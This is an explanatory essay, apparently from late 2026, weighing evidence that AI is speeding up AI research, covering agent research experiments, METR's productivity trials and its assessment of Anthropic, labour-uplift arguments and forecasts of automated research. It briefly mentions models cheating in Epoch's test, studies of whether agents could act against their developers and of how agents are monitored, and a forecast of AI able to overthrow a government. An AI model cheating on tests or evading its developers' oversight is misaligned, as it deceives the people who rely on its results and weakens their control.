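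The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Epoch chose a method that had succeeded, and most methods that human researchers try presumably don't. Nobody knows how many human teams would have matched SDPO with 3,000 hours of computing time. Fable 5 may have had a further disadvantage because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The test also covers only one invention. Owen expects the gap to narrow, since recent models score far better than those of a year ago would have.

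### Answering an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a research project that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted by human researchers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling a language model's personality traits, and the other was about detecting when data in tables have changed too much for a model to handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, and graphics chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

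They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the one on personality traits got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own.

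The agents went wrong when their ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personality traits had planned to compare three methods over about two days, but it settled on the first after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

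The agents could have their drafts reviewed by another copy of the model, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. Many of its criticisms matched those the human experts later made. The agents responded to these reviews by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have designed a better experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

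Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they had answered the same questions themselves, which could have biased them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the grades were so low that a modest bias wouldn't change the outcome, and the agents broke some of the conference's basic rules, such as the page limit. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold produced most of the same failures, although Sol found a realistic dataset.

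Unlike the models in Epoch's test, these agents didn't cheat. They dropped their ambitious initial claims when the evidence contradicted them, which made the papers more trustworthy but not more interesting.

Agents show the same weakness earlier in the process, when they choose their own research questions. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and wrote five complete papers with no research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers' novelty low and judged them good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but below the standard of a main conference. These ratings may be too generous, because the AI reviews in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were milder than the human ones. The paper concludes that agents most need to improve at "formulating questions that matter".

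### Whether AI makes programmers faster

A partial feedback loop only requires AI to make human researchers faster. The best-known experiment is METR's randomised trial from the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach (2026).

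Sceptics have often cited this result, but it describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates the following February:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
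| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so they alone don't prove that AI helped. METR thinks it did, and by more than these figures show, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

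Suppose that a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and that AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure only 17%. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers had several agents working at once, which makes the time spent on any single task hard to measure.

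METR's *Progress Report* (2026) therefore calls the method behind the 2025 slowdown result unreliable. That result is still good evidence that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is of little use for judging the agents of late 2026, which can work alone for far longer. Neither trial measured AI research, which involves more than writing code.

### Automatic scores and judgement

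In a small experiment, Kirgis and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5 the logs from pilot runs that had gone badly and asked it to improve the agents' scaffold. Fable 5 put too much weight on a single example and changed rules throughout without fixing the main problems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a much weaker model had more than doubled a benchmark score by rewriting a scaffold. That system tested the agent after every change and could discard changes that didn't work, whereas Fable 5 had to decide for itself what would count as a better scaffold for research.

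An automatic score isn't always enough. The models in Epoch's test of training methods had one and still failed. Each attempt required a training run, and chance affected every result. A model that speeds up a program, by contrast, can try a change, time it, and know almost immediately whether it helped. AI seems to do best when feedback is automatic and fast and requires little compute. Research on large models often lacks such feedback, because the benefits of some methods only appear in runs that use a lot of compute.

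How much poor judgement would slow a feedback loop depends on how much of AI progress needs good judgement. Anthropic argues that new ideas on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. It says most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude is already good at. If Anthropic is right, AI could speed up research a great deal while people continue to choose the direction. Kirgis and colleagues accept that they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Muon is a reason for caution, because it fell between a rare breakthrough and a routine fix, and AI agents have yet to produce anything like it in the speedrun.

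Developers may also be able to train judgement. The AI reviewers correctly rejected the agents' papers, even though the agents couldn't fix them. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, their verdicts could serve as the score in reinforcement learning, and open-ended research would become more like the tasks AI already does well. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A similar test would need to include some good papers to show whether the reviewers can tell the difference.

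## Evidence from inside AI companies

Experiments on AI research use tasks set up for the purpose, so they can't show how much AI helps a company build its next model. Most of the direct evidence of this comes from Anthropic. In June 2026 the company published figures on how its staff use Claude. In November, after eleven weeks with access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence so far of a partial feedback loop at a leading company, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

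### Code and research output

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude edit and run code. The amount of code merged per engineer had stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024.

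Neither figure measures research progress, and Anthropic concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes less effort to write, people produce more code of little value. For this reason, an October 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code. One example of such extra work comes from Anthropic, where Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but nobody at Anthropic had thought the job worth that much time, so it was presumably worth less than that to the company.

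Research also takes more than code. Suppose that a researcher's output depends equally on code and on everything else, such as thinking, interpreting results and talking to colleagues:

$$\text{output} = \sqrt{\text{code} \times \text{everything else}}$$

Eight times as much code would then multiply output by $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, if everything else stayed the same. If half of the code were useless, output would double. Progress would speed up by less than output, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. With the weight of 0.55 on labour from the theory of research, progress would be about 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.5 times as fast if half of the code were useless.

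In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of project that people would have worked on anyway, so the answers should exclude easy extra work like the 800 fixes. But respondents had to imagine working without AI, and in METR's first randomised trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat less than fourfold.

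METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explained what a fourfold gain would mean. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work per hour without it, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt considered a gain of that size very unlikely. Shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he had estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* a speed-up of about 1.6 times in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic.

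### How METR studied Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR tried to measure how fast the models improve as a result of all this work. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to METR's list of the material, which Mowshowitz quotes, they also had measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

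*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR did get their benchmark scores and the dates on which most employees could start using them. Those dates matter because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it. Including the unreleased models' scores makes it much harder to argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old pace, an argument someone could make from the released models alone. It also helped raise the estimated speed-up from 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

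METR disclosed some weaknesses in the arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but used free access to Claude for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

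### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
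| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, it got values from 1.1, a speed-up too small to need much explanation, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

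METR gives two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

The result also depends on Anthropic's normal pace of progress. The company may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal pace was 25% faster than METR measured for that period, the speed-up would shrink from 1.9 to about 1.5. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so fewer tasks are left to separate the strongest models.

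Most of the METR team concluded from the combined public and redacted evidence that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. AI is best at these tasks, and the judgement that research needs could be improving much more slowly.

### Why progress sped up

METR subjectively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

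Brinsa reports differing views in the interviews. One researcher recalled that coding up an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never got done, but said that people now test many more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, responding to METR's report. The post argues that the public frontier began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but that this reflected a single speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic's models also sped up once, by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic, nostalgebraist suggests, may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning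 later than OpenAI did.

This is a serious alternative because it predicts the size of the change without needing any feedback from AI. It also means that a year of steady progress at the doubled rate is weak evidence for a feedback loop, since OpenAI had the same progress without one. But OpenAI's lead in reasoning models doesn't explain why Anthropic's break came when it did, and by then coding agents had become good enough to be a plausible cause. METR's own account is compatible with both explanations, with ordinary causes starting the acceleration in late 2025 and AI sustaining it a year later. If nostalgebraist is right, the pace should stop rising once Anthropic has caught up in reinforcement learning, whereas better models should keep pushing it up if AI is the main cause.

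The evidence METR used to choose between such explanations is mostly secret. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could list what it had to leave out, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It warns that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

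How far to trust that judgement depends partly on METR's incentives. It needs companies' cooperation for future assessments, and it admits that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. But METR doesn't seem to have found what it hoped or expected to find. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Outsiders can at least partly check the doubling through AECI, but they have little besides METR's word for the 80%.

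### Anthropic's own threshold

In the summer, Anthropic had been closer to doubling its research speed with AI than its public statements suggested. Its August 2026 risk report said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

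METR read the private version, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so METR's complaint seems fair. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

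The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, the version in effect since July 2026 has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
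2. The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had read only the redacted public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

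That statement is consistent with METR's findings but doesn't confirm them. An expected doubling counts under the policy, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before any doubling had happened. The policy's baseline is also the fastest sustained earlier rate, which could be higher than the average METR used. A company has little to gain from telling investors that a safety threshold applies to it, but may gain from telling them its progress is exceptionally fast.

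### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have multiplied the useful work of human researchers by much more than two. She estimates this factor, called the labour uplift, at about 10.

The first step separates better methods from larger training runs. Effective compute is the product of the two, and METR found that training compute had not started to grow faster. All the acceleration therefore has to come from methods. If methods supplied a share $s$ of the earlier growth, measured in doublings, they now have to improve

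$$1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

times as fast. For $s$ equal to two thirds this is 2.5, and for one half it is 3. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This step is fairly safe. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency alongside fourfold growth in training compute makes $s$ about 0.44, which gives 3.3, and a sixfold gain makes it about 0.56, which gives 2.8.

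The second step separates researchers' labour from the compute for their experiments. If the two have equal weight and the supply of compute grows only as it did before, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup. Two to three times faster progress in methods then requires four to nine times as much labour. With a weight of 0.55 on labour instead of 0.5, the range is about 3.5 to 7.4. The exact weight matters little here, much less than the assumption about the supply of compute.

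The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the necessary uplift is about 10, up from between 4 and 9.

This last guess is the least certain part of the argument, and the simple research model suggests a larger number. Suppose efficiency used to triple every year, has improved 2.5 times as fast for six months, and becomes twice as hard to improve each time it doubles. In those six months, it would have grown by a factor of $3^{1.25}$, or 3.9, instead of the usual 1.7, making it 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. Research input would therefore have to be $2.5 \times 2.3$, or about 5.7, times its normal level. If the whole increase has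 to come from labour, which has a weight of one half, the uplift is $5.7^2$, or about 32.

Hardly anyone at Anthropic claims that much. So either the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly than in the example, the acceleration is smaller or more recent, or something besides labour has increased. Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain.

She points out that it fits what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. But staff voted by adding emoji to a message, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. A person who now sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may honestly report a large speed-up and still wait as long for the results.

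Cotra's figure means that it is as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passes. This is a stronger claim than saying that each researcher now leads a team of ten, because a team of ten rarely does ten times as much useful work as one person. In April, Greenblatt doubted a fourfold uplift of this kind, although the models have improved since.

### How much of the credit belongs to computing power

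In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes the assumption in Cotra's second step that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas ready to test, so each additional chip becomes more useful for research. A sensible company would then increase its R&D compute, the computing power it uses for experiments and other research.

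Suppose AI multiplies labour by $K$ and the company multiplies its R&D compute by $K$ as well. Research input then grows by

$$K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the increase comes from labour and 45% from compute. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. AI's own share is then $0.55 \times 80\%$, or 44%, and compute's share is 36%. The remaining 20% has other causes.

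The same reasoning lowers the labour uplift required. If compute grows with labour, a 2.5-fold increase in research input needs a labour uplift of 2.5, compared with about 6 under Cotra's assumption. In the example with harder ideas, the uplift falls from 32 to 5.7. These lower figures are much easier to believe, which counts in Tadepalli's favour.

Some of METR's interviews also support Tadepalli. One researcher described being able to "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". Testing more ideas takes more experiments, which need more compute. METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Tadepalli notes that it doesn't rule out faster growth in R&D compute.

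Tadepalli answers several objections. One is that Anthropic may have added less compute because each extra unit gets more expensive as a company buys more, or takes more away from training and customers. But for AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of one more unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. Another objection is that Anthropic may have been slow to reallocate its chips. In that case, it would have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading company neglected that decision. A third objection is that labour might deserve a weight of 90% instead of 55%. He responds by citing Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend less on staff than on R&D compute.

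All this is a prediction of what a rational company would have done. Anthropic has not published how much its R&D compute grew. METR had access to data on compute and still arrived at 80%. Its reasons are redacted, so we can't tell whether it had already accounted for Tadepalli's point.

Even if Tadepalli's numbers are right, AI may still be responsible for the extra compute. In his account, Anthropic adds chips to research because AI has made its researchers more productive, so without AI it would have had less reason to add them. If we are comparing with what would have happened without AI, we should therefore credit AI with the full 80%. AI also brings in revenue that helps pay for the chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, compared with three to four times at OpenAI.

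The 44% figure instead measures how much of the speed-up would remain if research compute stopped growing faster than before. This is often more useful for Good's argument, because the supply of chips can't grow as fast as software can improve. A company can quickly move chips from customers to research, but it would soon run out of chips to move.

The choice also affects whether Anthropic has met its threshold, because the policy distinguishes AI's contribution from that of faster growth in compute. The table shows the rate of progress, relative to the old rate, counting only AI's share of the acceleration.

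| Overall speed-up | AI's share is 44% | AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 3 times | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |

At METR's central estimate, AI alone does not account for a full doubling under either share. The policy sets a weaker condition, that the acceleration be plausibly attributable to AI, and Anthropic has decided that this condition is met.

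### OpenAI and Google

Comparable evidence from other companies is much thinner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but METR examined whether such agents could act against their developers' wishes, not how fast research was progressing. Bot Mutiny mentions a later three-week exercise inside OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research tested how well the company monitors its agents.

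The public evidence on OpenAI's research is mixed. Its pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026, which could be due to AI's help or to a backlog of human research. nostalgebraist's comparison shows that OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024 and has not doubled again so far. Naam's reading of OpenAI's own figures implies that its models could reliably finish only very short pieces of real work. At Google, the clearest documented gain is from 2025, when AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

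OpenAI and Google may have the kind of acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, since they have similar models and similar reasons to use them, but neither has published the data that would show it. METR's figure may not hold across the industry, especially since the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

### Which parts of Good's loop exist

At Anthropic, AI now does most of the work after someone sets a goal. It writes the code, runs the experiments and measures the results. It also fixes the computer systems used for research. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

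By May 2026, Claude was succeeding in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model judged success. Claude also reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

The results of this work go into new models, which then help with the next round. This creates a partial feedback loop, and METR's assessment suggests that it is already strong enough to change the company's overall pace. The evidence doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because METR has measured only one change of pace. In a self-sustaining loop, each generation would speed up the next by enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic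 redacted the details of that analysis as well.

People still choose the goals and decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic reports that Claude remains far behind them at these decisions. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". People also hire the staff, raise the money, buy the chips and decide how much of the computing power goes to research. Machines at Anthropic do a growing share of the work on designs that people have asked for, whereas in Good's loop they would do the designing without needing human researchers.

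## Evidence from forecasts

Nobody has yet seen AI do frontier AI research without people, so any date for it is a forecast. By November 2026, several well-known forecasters expected it within about two years. Their forecasts are some evidence, since they follow the field closely and a few work at AI companies. But forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated AI progress, and many of them changed their minds after reading the same METR assessment.

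### Forecasts that can now be scored

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that AI would reach a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the faster recent trend continued. About seven weeks later, in early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours, and she wrote that she now expected more than 100 hours.

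The new guess may be too high. At the pace Faisal reports, the horizon would grow from about a working week in November to only about 50 hours by the end of December. METR has changed its tasks since January, so neither comparison is exact.

In her forecasts for 2025, Cotra overestimated progress on almost every benchmark but underestimated AI companies' combined annualised revenue, which reached about $30.5 billion rather than the $17 billion she expected. In January 2026 she also named tasks that AI would still be unable to do by December, with about 80% confidence in each. One was to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics journal would publish. That prediction failed by October, when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours, according to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Another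 was to win at the game Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player, which AI has not yet done.

The best-known forecast that proved too fast, at least at first, is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. Its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later. When they published it in April 2025, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench was about 64%, and the scenario predicted 85% by the end of August. That August, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score was 75%, so it had risen about half as much as predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied, agreeing that progress seemed slower than in *AI 2027*.

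*Second Thoughts* describes a later scoring by the scenario's authors, which put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace and AI's help with research at only 17% of what they had predicted. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The prediction about AI's help with research, which matters most for Good's argument, had gone from looking far too fast to looking too slow. Some of that reversal may come from a change in method, since the 17% wasn't based on METR's data.

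Lifland and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario. Their forecasts have moved a lot. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and said they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR reported a speed-up that had a probability of under 4% in their most aggressive forecast. The forecast was probably too narrow, although events this unlikely do sometimes happen.

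In March 2025 Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The deadline is still a few months away, but no model could do the varied work of Epoch AI's staff in November, so Greenblatt will probably be right. He has also overestimated the pace of progress, since the eight-hour horizon he had thought possible by August 2025 arrived about half a year later.

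### The range of current forecasts

Forecasters choose different milestones, which makes their dates hard to compare. Clark's milestone in *Automating AI Research* (2026) is AI research with no people involved, so that a system could build its own successor. Greenblatt's estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is for a very similar milestone, full automation of AI research.

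Lifland and colleagues forecast a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so capable that a company with one would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) uses the same milestone in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave their odds of an intelligence explosion in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation published by Patel (2026).

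| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI research without people | over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research | just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
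| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, in Patel | November 2026 | Explosion producing AI better than any human expert | over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Explosion producing AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
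| Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | Full automation | median of 2040 |

Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. Clark and Greenblatt give probabilities that differ by a factor of two for nearly the same milestone and deadline, though both rely on public benchmarks and think AI has become very good at programming.

Whether an explosion happens before 2029 will be only weak evidence about whose forecasting method is better. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the probability at 60%, compared with Erdil's 20%. If no explosion happens, the result favours Erdil by two to one, because he gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 40%. If one does happen, it favours Kokotajlo by three to one. Since neither result would tell us much, examining the assumptions behind the forecasts is more useful.

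### Forecasts that extend a trend

The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 mostly extends recent trends. Lifland and colleagues start from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the change. They take this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, probably because they divide the doubling on a logarithmic scale, where $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$. They then use several methods to get a date:

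| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The labour uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| The share of research tasks automated at Anthropic keeps rising | late 2027 |
| The uplift gained per point on the Epoch index keeps increasing | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

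The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so they can arrive at a date in 2027 without an intelligence explosion. That date requires only another year or so of progress like the last year's, in which models keep improving at the skills where they are still weak.

Research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, is the hardest of these to extrapolate. Agents that tried to answer open research questions did worst at this, and Anthropic's tests of it are only about a year old. Patel reports that Claude "led" over 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. That share can't pass 100%, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to Claude, so the automation trend could easily be a sigmoid.

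Clark extrapolates from benchmark trends. CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce the results of published papers. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. PostTrainBench tests how well AI agents can improve small language models by training them further. In spring 2026, agents scored between 25% and 28%, compared with 51% for human researchers. Clark concludes that AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development.

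Getting from there to research without people requires another assumption. Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radically new ideas. Like Anthropic, he argues that most progress doesn't need them, and he adds that models may become creative enough "if scaling trends continue". Nothing more impressive had replaced AlphaGo's famous Move 37 in ten years, which he counts as a weak sign against this. The autumn's mathematics has weakened that doubt. Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic, and Axios' *Intelligence explosion* (2026) calls the company's publicity around self-improvement partly "a positioning play". But his benchmark evidence is public, so readers can check it without trusting Anthropic.

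Patel's forecast depends on an analogy with mathematics. At the start of 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Then he watched AI solve hundreds of open problems by persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He thinks this style of problem-solving suits AI research even better than mathematics, because AI companies care more about whether a method works than why. On this view, the models' weakness at asking deep questions, which Ord has stressed, matters less.

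The analogy requires AI research to have scores as reliable as a proof checker. Cindy Wu objected that choosing a score that models can't game is most of the work. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that several good scores exist, including loss on unseen text and how fast a model masters an unfamiliar video game. It also cites a study Patel funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without experts from other fields.

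This answers part of Wu's objection. But OpenAI's loss barely changed while its reasoning models improved a great deal, so a researcher guided by loss alone would have missed the improvement. Proofs are also easy to check, whereas testing a new training method may require a large and expensive run.

### What happens after AI takes over the research

The larger disagreement is about what follows automation. In her November post, Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, with faster research producing models that speed up research further, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

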